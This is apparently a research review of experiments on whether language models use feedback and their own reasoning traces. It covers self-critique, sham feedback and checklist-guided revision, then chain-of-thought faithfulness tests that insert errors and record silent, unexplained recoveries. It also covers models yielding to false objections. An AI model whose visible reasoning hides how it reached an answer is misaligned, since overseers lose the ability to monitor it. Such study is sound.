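If GPT-4 had the same independent 16% chance of success on every attempt, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.84^15, or about 93%. The observed 40% is far lower because some graphs are much harder for GPT-4 than others. If GPT-4 solves graph i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, its expected score with k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all the graphs. This average can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the pᵢ, and it can be much lower.

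Suppose GPT-4 has a 40% chance of solving each of 40 graphs on any attempt, and no chance of solving the other 60. One attempt then solves 0.4 × 40 = 16 graphs on average, as observed. Five attempts solve about 37, and fifteen solve 40 × (1 − 0.6^15), which is almost exactly 40. Further attempts add almost nothing, because GPT-4 has already solved nearly all the graphs it can.

The two scores come from different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. Stechly and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for the single attempt, which makes the output nearly deterministic, and 1 for the 15 samples. Differences in difficulty between graphs still fit the results much better than a uniform drop in the success rate at the higher temperature. If that rate had been just over 3% on every graph, 15 samples would also have solved 40% of the graphs, but five would have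 solved only about 16% and 25 about 57%. Five samples actually came close to 40%, and 25 solved 44% in a later version of the experiment.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to identify the correct answer. In the later experiment, taking the most common of 15 answers solved 14% of the graphs, no better than a single attempt.

### Three more puzzles and an exception

That later experiment, reported in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), extended the design to three more tasks, again with GPT-4 and 100 problems per task. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it has to plan a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same underlying problems but renames the actions and conditions to obscure them. For example, one action is to "succumb"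 an object.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 critiques and stops | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier, binary feedback | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier, all errors | Not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Verifier, 15 samples | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
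| Verifier, 25 samples | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 made each kind of mistake as a checker, using separate sets of proposed answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

These error rates explain much of the self-critique results. A checker that accepts only about 4% of correct colourings would keep fewer than one of the 16 that GPT-4 gets right at the first attempt. GPT-4 rejected correct answers much less often in Blocksworld, the only task on which its own critique and stopping decisions improved the score.

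On three of the four tasks, more detailed feedback made little difference. In Game of 24, the loop did somewhat better than 15 samples but worse than 25. The comparison with 25 samples may be fair, because the model has to reprocess the whole conversation for each round of feedback but only the original question for each sample.

Blocksworld is the clear exception to Stechly and colleagues' statement that the level of feedback made very little difference. Feedback that named the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for binary feedback and 68% for 15 samples. The 27-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is far too large to attribute to chance, even with 100 problems. A few more samples would not have reached 87% either, since going from 15 to 25 added only four points.

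In Blocksworld, the feedback identifies the move that can't be carried out and the condition it violates. That may be more useful than being told that two vertices have the same colour, because the model can repair the plan from that move onwards. But the same kind of feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, where the problems have the same structure. GPT-4 may have been able to use the information only when it came in familiar terms. The Blocksworld result still rules out a general claim that GPT-4 ignores the content of its feedback.

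### Reasoning models

All of these results come from GPT-4, in 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models, which generate a long reasoning trace before they answer, are much better at the same puzzles. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld versions.

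They also report that putting o1 models in a loop with a sound verifier improved performance further. This doesn't show that the feedback helped, because the loop also gave the models more attempts. A brief literature search found no study that repeats the full comparison with a reasoning model, including deliberately false feedback and an equal number of independent samples. It remains unclear whether newer models would use accurate feedback better or reject false feedback more reliably.

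Repeating the experiment would require harder problems. On the original Blocksworld set, o1-preview failed only about 13 of the 600 problems, which leaves almost no room for feedback to make a difference. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that take at least 20 moves, so it would be better to start with those.

### Sham feedback

Some recent studies give the model placebo feedback, which looks like feedback but has no relevant content. This separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of receiving any feedback at all. İşcan (2026) used this design in *Falsification, Not Exposure* to study program repair by three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

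İşcan selected 290 pairs of a model and a programming task in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each model then had four more attempts in every condition. A task counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible tests and a second set of tests that never appeared in the prompt. The real feedback listed up to six failed tests, with their inputs and outputs. The sham feedback had the same number of bullet points but contained generic statements about requirements.

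| What the model saw besides the task | Tasks solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its own failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and sham feedback | 11 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |

The comparison between real and sham feedback is quite well controlled, because both conditions included the failed program, the same instruction to correct it and the same layout, and the prompts were almost equally long on average. Of the tasks solved in only one of the two conditions, 22 were solved with real feedback and seven with sham feedback, so the content of the feedback seems to have mattered. Yet the best feedback only matched four fresh attempts without feedback. Showing a model its failed program appears to have done harm that the test results then offset.

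A tie between feedback and repeated sampling could therefore mean either that the feedback is useless or that it helps, but seeing the failed attempt does enough harm to cancel the benefit. The graph-colouring results give little sign of such a trade-off, because GPT-4 scored about the same with and without its earlier attempts, and details of its errors added nothing. In Blocksworld, binary feedback scored eight points below 15 samples, while feedback that named the first error scored 19 points above them. That pattern would fit a trade-off, although the eight-point difference could easily be chance.

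İşcan's evidence that the content of feedback helps is not very robust. In a small sample of 60 other pairs, real feedback did worse than sham feedback. In later runs, which İşcan had not preregistered, the two strongest kinds of feedback did no better than sham versions. The models are also tiny by current standards, so we may not learn much from them about how a leading model would use a failed test.

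*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a possible reason why failed attempts cause harm. It concerns small language models that act as agents by issuing commands, known as calls, to other software. When a call fails, the agent usually receives a record of the call and the error message before it tries again. That record is accurate, but it can make the model more likely to repeat the same call.

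To check whether any record of failure would have this effect, the experiment replaced the failed call and its error message with a different call and that call's error message. The log-probability of the original call fell by 13.7 natural-log units, which means the model was about 900,000 times as likely to produce that exact call when the record contained it as when the record contained the other call. The ratio is so large partly because the probability of an exact string of many tokens can be extremely small to begin with. Even so, the size of the difference suggests copying, and it probably understates the effect because the two calls shared most of their tokens.

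Feedback from real users gives mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares answers that a stronger model wrote from scratch with answers it wrote after seeing the user's feedback on the original reply. In conversations from the LMSYS dataset, the answers written without feedback beat the original reply 81% of the time, and the answers written with feedback beat it 89% of the time. But when the two kinds of answer were compared directly, those written with feedback won only 48% of the time when the evaluation took the feedback into account, and 19% when it did not. The 19% may be misleading, because users often ask for something new, and an evaluation that leaves out their request could penalise an answer for meeting it.

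A stricter test is to give the model real feedback that was written for a different draft. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which revised its own drafts on writing tasks. The critiques came from another copy of the model, trained to give advice that Qwen3-8B could act on. In the sham condition, the researchers shuffled the critiques so that every draft received one meant for another draft. This keeps the style and typical content of the feedback but makes it irrelevant to the text being revised.

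| Feedback | Change in score from 72.33 |
|---|---|
| None, just an instruction to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same generic advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | +2.78 |

Revising without any critique produced about a third of the improvement that came from revising with a matching critique. The rest seems to depend on whether the feedback is about the right draft. Here too, answers improved slightly after feedback that did not fit them, but matching feedback did considerably better. Unlike a colouring, a piece of writing can improve by degrees, so following one good suggestion can raise its score even if other problems remain.

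## Experiments in which more accurate feedback gives better answers

Of the four puzzles given to GPT-4, only Blocksworld showed a clear advantage for detailed feedback over a simple verdict of right or wrong. Models also give better answers with more accurate or more specific feedback on several other kinds of task, including programming, contest mathematics and essay questions. Few of the experiments separate accuracy from specificity, because feedback that describes an error correctly usually also contains more information about the solution.

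### Better explanations of why a program fails

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, broke program repair into stages. A model writes a Python program, and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If the program fails, a model explains the fault using the code and the error message, and a model then writes a new program from that explanation. The experiment uses the same tests to decide when to stop and to score the result, so the pass-or-fail verdict is correct by the experiment's own standard, whoever writes the explanation.

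Because explaining and repairing are separate stages, the researchers could give each to a different model. Code Llama, a small open model, repaired more programs with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than with its own, and GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's. In every pairing, repair with another model's explanations also had a higher success rate than repeated sampling with the same number of programs. Models that used their own explanations did not consistently have this advantage. For example, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each.

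In a small follow-up, replacing GPT-4's explanations of the faults with people's raised the share of repaired programs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could evidently fix many faults that it had failed to explain. But people may also have described the fix in their explanations, so part of the gain could come from hints about the solution.

### Four amounts of help with a single error

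Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, varied how much information a model received about its error. They started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had Gemini 3 Flash add an error to each in four different ways. One way was to remove an essential detail. For example, a command to delete inactive users from a database might lose its condition and so delete every user.

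Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then revised the flawed answers. A stronger Gemini model with access to the intended correction judged whether each revision had made it.

| What the model learned about the error | Corrected by Gemini 3 Flash | Corrected by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was one | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What it was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

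The two middle rows come from 400 flawed answers. Gemini's other two scores match those for all 2,000, so its column may mix samples, and differences of about three points between rows are too small to be sure of. But the scores follow the same order for both models, and Qwen3-8B's total gain is large.

An explanation of the fix eliminated a similar proportion of each model's failures, 68% for Gemini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, benefits far more. Its gain in percentage points was far larger, but it also had many more failures to correct.

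The study also offers an explanation for the mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, where answers written with the user's feedback often lost to answers written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the revision written with feedback had corrected the error, and asked a language model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 80.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The judge could detect the errors in a simpler comparison, where it preferred the original answer to the flawed copy at least 96% of the time. It seems to have missed a single wrong detail when the rest of the text had also changed.

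When the experiment was repeated with feedback from real conversations, the share of resolved complaints rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. This evidence is weaker because human annotators and the automatic judge agreed much less about the real complaints (Cohen's kappa of 0.24) than about the deliberate errors (0.81).

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

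If a model gets excellent feedback, does it use all of it? Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten further attempts at each question they got wrong. (Jiang also led the replication of Self-Refine.) A program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop if they matched, so accuracy could not fall. The feedback came at three levels:

- binary feedback
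- an analysis by the model itself, with access to the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, with the same access

The researchers removed the final answer from the feedback, but the feedback could still contain much of the solution. In their example, a man has 58 golf balls and loses 23, leaving 35, then loses two more. The model subtracts the two from 58 instead of 35. The feedback gives 35 as the correct number to subtract from, so the model only has to compute 35 − 2.

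Three Llama models received both binary feedback and GPT-4.1 mini's analysis. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from a US mathematics contest, the analysis raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points (eight problems) for two of the models and 33.3 points (ten problems) for the third. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gains were 6.6 to 13.1 points. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, because the models had the same number of attempts with binary feedback.

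Even so, every model stayed below its target accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback it receives. Poor feedback lowers the target. After ten further attempts, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA.

On GPQA, models often went back to the same one or two options. Each question has only four, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored the rest of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues partly corrected the repetition by drawing 25 answers at each attempt and discarding any that had already failed. Scores rose but remained below the target.

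The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 left some questions unsolved. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to Claude not following good feedback, and most of the rest to the feedback itself. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. Some of the percentages may be based on very few questions. For example, the split on GPQA for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking was 85.7% to 14.3%, which matches six failures of one kind and one of the other.

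"Not following" can also include cases where a model doesn't know enough to follow the feedback. In one case, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback told it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, without naming the crop. Llama ignored the verdict and repeated "wheat", but the advice would have been of little use to a model that didn't already know the history.

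In more than 95% of cases, the models said they understood the feedback and were willing to change their view, yet failed to make the correction. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, predicted correction better than these statements did. Jiang and colleagues found that answers with little variation, which they treat as confident, were more resistant to correction. The average probability of the words in an answer, by contrast, showed no clear relationship with improvement on multiplication problems.

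### Naming the missing requirements

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores answers against checklists because an answer to an open-ended question can be partly right. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and have an average of 9.9 yes-or-no checklist items each. GPT-4.1 marks each item, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them.

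Each model had five turns. In unguided refinement, it received no feedback and had to decide what to change and when to stop. In guided refinement, feedback after each turn identified the items it had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for five of the 34 models, all released by 2025.

| | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
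| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

The low first scores may understate how good the answers were, because many failed answers may have needed only one or two additions. A model with an independent 88% chance of satisfying each of ten items would satisfy all ten only 28% of the time (0.88^10), about as often as GPT-5 did.

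In a condition between unguided and guided refinement, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist but let them work out how to meet it. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% without the checklist and 94.7% with full guidance. Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% and 69.7%. For both models, the checklist alone gave about two-thirds of the benefit of full guidance.

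RefineBench is weaker evidence about error-finding than it first appears, because the feedback and the score come from the same checklist. A guided model is therefore told exactly what it will be graded on. A critic who hadn't seen the checklist might give equally accurate feedback and produce a smaller gain.

The best-controlled comparison comes from a version in which models received feedback on only half of the items. They met the requirements named in the feedback but continued to struggle with the others. Both halves had the benefit of the same extra turns, so the difference must come from what the feedback contained. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tyen and colleagues whose title makes a similar distinction about reasoning: *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!*

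### Revision with no outside check

Without a checklist, tests or a correct answer to rely on, a model may spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Wu and colleagues' formula for the change in accuracy can be rewritten to give the accuracy after one round. With a for accuracy before revision, b for the chance of spoiling a right answer and r for the chance of repairing a wrong one, it becomes

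a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Suppose two models each correct 20% of their wrong answers and spoil 10% of their right ones. A weak model that starts at 40% accuracy improves to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. A strong model that starts at 90% falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Revision raises accuracy only when a, the accuracy before revision, is below r/(r + b), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and b is the share of right answers it spoils. Here that threshold is two-thirds. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both models closer to two-thirds, and the strong model eventually loses its whole advantage. At 90% accuracy, the strong model would gain from revision only if it spoiled fewer than 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2% of its right answers. If an outside check keeps right answers from being spoiled,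 b is zero and accuracy can't fall.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-correction is unreliable without the correct label to determine when to stop, according to Wang and Li's summary in *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023).

More recent results support this for mathematics but not for every task. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on ten benchmarks. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the model scored 80.2% without revision. Self-refinement raised the score to 84.4% when the model could use the correct answers to identify its errors, and lowered it to 73.0% when it could not. If the drafts were as accurate as the model's unrevised answers, that 7.2-point fall means self-refinement made at least 9% of the correct drafts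 wrong, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. Across all ten benchmarks, however, self-refinement without the correct answers raised the average score from 60.9 to 65.0, with large gains on common-sense questions. With the correct answers, the average rose to 72.8.

RefineBench (Lee and colleagues) reports how often answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed between right and wrong from one turn to the next, which allows a direct estimate of b and r. These figures appear to count checklist items, since 45.3% were right at first and only 8.1% of whole answers passed.

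| Unguided revision | Right before | Spoiled (b) | Repaired (r) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 44.1% |
| Second | 44.1% | 43% | 14% | 33.1% |

The first revision changed little. The second repaired more items but spoiled far more. The share of answers that passed in full rose only from 8.5% to 8.6% in that round, so most of the spoiled items were probably in answers that had already failed. Lee and colleagues' example of a third-turn response consists mostly of reassurance that the previous answer is sound. If some third-turn responses commented on the earlier answer without restating it, GPT-4.1 may have marked their items as missing, which would inflate the count of spoiled items.

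Training might improve the two rates. Han and colleagues trained models to revise their reasoning as they wrote it, instead of after finishing a draft. During training, they compared each answer that contained revisions with the average of several answers without any. A revised answer gained 1 point if it was clearly better, lost 1 if it was clearly worse, and lost half a point if it was about the same, to discourage needless changes.

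Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 55.9 to 61.7, and Qwen3-8B's rose by 8.2 points. About four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from two of the ten benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of summarisation. Its score on GSM8K didn't change, and its score on one of the common-sense tests fell. The main comparison doesn't include a model given the same training without the reward for good revisions, so some of the improvement may not come from self-correction.

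Han and colleagues also tested five other training methods, most of which teach a model to correct or refine its own answers. Three left Qwen2.5-7B with a lower average than before training. This isn't strong evidence against any particular method, since researchers may not get the best possible results when they rerun rival methods, but it suggests that a method that works for one model and set of tasks may not transfer easily to others. Instructing the untrained model to revise as it wrote also reduced its average, to 40.2.

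### Right answers and false objections

In the code-repair and Feedback Friction experiments, models received feedback only on wrong answers. In RefineBench's guided refinement, the feedback listed only requirements that the answer had failed to meet. A model that accepted every objection would do well in all three, but it would also abandon a correct answer whenever someone objected to it.

The one-round formula can include this risk. Suppose that a critic objects to every wrong answer and to a fraction f of the right ones, and that the model changes an answer only after an objection. If b and r now stand for the chances of spoiling and repairing an answer that has drawn an objection,

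a′ = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)r

If a model is right 80% of the time and b and r are both 0.5, a critic that never objects to a right answer raises its accuracy to 90%, while one that objects to every answer lowers it to 50%. Criticism improves this model's accuracy only if f, the share of right answers the critic objects to, is below 25%. That threshold is lower for more accurate models.

There is little direct evidence on b after false objections. GPT-4 complied with complaints about correctly coloured edges, which suggests that b may be high, but those colourings were wrong as a whole, so changing them couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues cite two earlier papers, *The Earth Is Flat Because...* and *Can ChatGPT Defend Its Belief in Truth?*, as evidence that misleading feedback can lead models astray.

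This affects how to interpret Feedback Friction. If a model's confident answers are usually right, its reluctance to change them could protect it from bad feedback. Jiang and colleagues measured the harm of that reluctance when answers were wrong, but their experiment could not measure the benefit when answers were right. Someone could measure both by giving the same model true objections to wrong answers and equally detailed false objections to right ones.

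### Why the content of feedback matters more on some tasks

Unlike in graph colouring, many of the errors are local. A model can restore a missing condition in a database command, or add a missing point to an essay, without changing anything else. Repairing a colouring can create new conflicts. Errors in Blocksworld are closer to the local kind.

The number of possible answers also matters, mainly because it affects the chance that another attempt will succeed. Each rejection on GPQA rules out one of four options, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 85.9% with binary feedback alone. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so each rejection rules out only one of 1,000 answers, and Maverick solved only 14 of the 30 problems with the same feedback. Adding GPT-4.1 mini's analysis raised accuracy by far more percentage points on AIME than on GPQA, but it eliminated half of the remaining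 failures on AIME and three-quarters on GPQA. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that the feedback's content matters more when there are more possible answers.

A bad diagnosis can make a model lose a right answer if the model itself decides when to stop, but it only wastes an attempt if a reliable outside check decides. In graph colouring, that check and the extra attempts accounted for the entire gain. The code repair experiments and Feedback Friction also used an outside check, yet better feedback still helped, so who decides when to stop can't fully explain why feedback quality matters more in some tasks than in others.

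Access to the solution may be just as important. GPT-4 could in principle have worked out the list of wrong edges from the graph, and the list gives no hint of what a correct colouring looks like. GPT-4.1 mini, however, had the correct answer, often with a worked solution, and was told to explain which steps were wrong or how to reach that answer. To isolate the effect of accuracy, an experiment would need to compare true and false diagnoses that are equally specific and reveal none of the solution.

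## Experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning

Experimenters can edit a reasoning trace much as they edit feedback. They stop the trace partway, change a step or add a new one, and let the model write the rest. They then compare the resulting answer with the answer from the unedited trace.

Suppose a reasoning trace consists of steps s₁ to sₙ and leads to the answer a. The experimenter keeps the steps before sₖ, replaces sₖ with a false version and deletes everything after it. The model then writes new steps and a new answer, a′. If both a and a′ are correct, the model has recovered from the error.

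If the experimenter makes the first step of the pencil problem (3 × 12 − 9 = 27) read 3 × 12 = 38, the trace might continue in any of these ways:

| What the model does | Text after "3 × 12 = 38" | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the error through | 38 − 9 = 29. | 29 |
| Notices and corrects it | Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 38. 36 − 9 = 27. | 27 |
| Recovers silently | So 27 pencils remain. | 27 |

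An answer of 29 is good evidence that the model used the 38, but an answer of 27 doesn't show that it ignored the trace, because it may have noticed and corrected the error. The trace can show such a correction even when the model doesn't acknowledge it, as when the model writes 36 − 9 = 27 without mentioning that the earlier step had 38.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran two tests on a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, the assistant wrote 100 reasoning traces, averaging four sentences each. In the early answering test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and had the assistant answer immediately. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there. The researchers measured how often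 the answer differed from the one given after the full original trace, whether or not either answer was right.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Task | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
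| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The assistant's answers depended on its reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without any, and least in school science, where it hardly needed any. This fits the question-solvability confound. LogiQA is an exception, because the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's.

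Adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting text from it did on every task, but part of that difference may be due to random variation in sampling. After each inserted mistake, the model sampled a new continuation, which might have led to a different answer even without the mistake. A better control would be to sample a second continuation from the same point with the original sentence in place.

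Multiple-choice questions can also hide the effect of an inserted mistake. In one example, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question asks what share of the population has at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changes 24% to 20%. The assistant correctly calculates 20% of 30% as 6%, which isn't among the options, and then picks 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the assistant had picked 7.2%, the test would have counted its answer as unchanged, even though its reasoning had followed the mistake.

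Researchers still use these tests. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied them to prompts that split a question into subquestions. Inserted mistakes changed the answer most often when the model answered each subquestion separately. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses them to compare models' reliance on reasoning across languages.

### Recoveries with and without a visible repair

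In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) had people read the transcripts to find out how models recover from inserted errors, which a count of changed answers doesn't show. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models, on word problems from the MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K datasets.

For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 300 traces with valid reasoning and a correct answer. A program changed one number in the trace and deleted everything after it. The model continued from there, and the researchers then prompted it again for a single numerical answer. They checked the cases by hand and discarded those in which carrying the error through would not make the answer wrong.

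Three undergraduates sorted the recoveries into five types. Yee and colleagues call three of these "faithful": the model writes that there was an error, recalculates, or writes the correct value right after the wrong one. In the other two, "unfaithful" types, the correct value appears later with no sign of how the model got it, or incoherent text follows the error. "Faithful" here describes how well the text supports the answer, so "visible repair" and "unexplained recovery" are clearer names.

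Silent recoveries, in which the model never mentions the error, include all unexplained recoveries and those visible repairs where the model simply redoes the calculation. The published rates do not separate these repairs from explicit corrections, so the rate of unexplained recovery is only a minimum for the rate of silent recovery.

In the first experiment, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the result of a calculation. The table pools the four datasets, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

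| Model and error | Recovered | Visible repair | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, +1 | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-4, +101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus, +1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus, +101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, +1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B, +101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 made more visible repairs and fewer unexplained recoveries. Claude's additional recoveries were all unexplained. Llama had more of both kinds, which contradicts the paper's summary that whatever raised one rate lowered the other.

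This experiment only weakly supports Yee and colleagues' conclusion that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. GPT-4 made visible repairs in 87% of cases, so unexplained recoveries could account for at most 13%. A single process that detects errors, combined with a tendency to comment on glaring ones, could produce the same result.

Claude's recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher when the error added 101 to a number in the trace than when it added 1. A model that ignored its trace and worked only from the question would recover equally well from both errors, so the number in the trace must have affected the answer in at least a quarter of cases. Almost none of Claude's recoveries included a visible repair. A recovery without a visible repair is therefore not enough to show that a model made no use of its trace.

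### Typos, warnings and repeated errors

Yee and colleagues then tried to make the models expect errors. In one condition, they replaced ten characters before the wrong number with random ones, leaving all the other numbers intact. GPT-4's recovery rate rose from 77% to 87%, mainly through visible repairs. Llama's rose from 60% to 68%. Claude's rose from 68% to 99%, and nearly all of its recoveries were unexplained. The random characters contain no information about the correct number. They may have led Claude to expect further errors or to rely less on a garbled trace.

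Directly warning the models in the prompt to notice and fix mistakes had a different effect. Visible repairs rose from 3% to 15% of cases for Claude and from 4% to 8% for Llama. Claude's overall recovery rate rose to 75%, while Llama's fell slightly, to 58%. A warning can evidently make more of a model's repairs visible without making it recover more often.

The last experiment tested only GPT-4 and varied where the error was. A *copying error* changes a number that appears correctly earlier, as if the pencil trace began with 3 × 14 instead of 3 × 12. A *calculation error* changes a new result, as in 3 × 12 = 38. A *propagated error* also repeats the wrong result later in the trace.

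| Error | Recovered | Visible repair | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 97% | 66% | 31% |
| Calculation | 77% | 57% | 20% |
| Propagated | 41% | 18% | 23% |

Repeating a wrong result made visible repairs much rarer but left the overall rate of unexplained recovery about the same. This is better evidence for two mechanisms, because both rates could have changed substantially. But the overall rate averages opposite changes across datasets, with unexplained recoveries rising from 21% to 41% on SVAMP and falling from 27% to 14% on GSM8K.

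A model can also correct an inserted error only partly. In one example, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The edited trace twice gives Samantha $123 instead of $125. In its continuation, the model uses the $123 to give Daisy $173, then goes back to $125 for Samantha without comment and adds 100 + 125 + 173 to get $398 instead of $400. The score records only a failure to recover, even though the model corrected Samantha's amount after using the wrong one.

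### Seven changes to the traces of reasoning models

Reasoning models often question their own steps as they write. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved. The researchers changed each model's own reasoning trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, then had that model write eight continuations from each change.

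The researchers made seven kinds of change. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not one of the nine models being tested, wrote the new steps, false facts, off-topic openings and paraphrases. The table averages the nine models' results in mathematics, and the underlying figures appear to be the shares of individual continuations that are right. The paper's main measure instead counts a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations are right.

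| Change to the trace | Right answers, change at 10% | Right answers, change at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Add a wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Scatter random characters through a step | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| Replace a step with a Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Replace a step with the start of off-topic reasoning | 86.2% | 93.5% |
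| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | 86.5% | 96.3% |

The difference between the first two rows approximates the causal gap for accuracy, because the same outside model wrote both steps. It is under one percentage point. The correct step is also a useful baseline for the smallest model. On problems it had already solved, that model answered correctly 81.6% of the time after an early wrong step and 85.1% of the time after a correct one, so most of its failures after the wrong step probably had little to do with the error.

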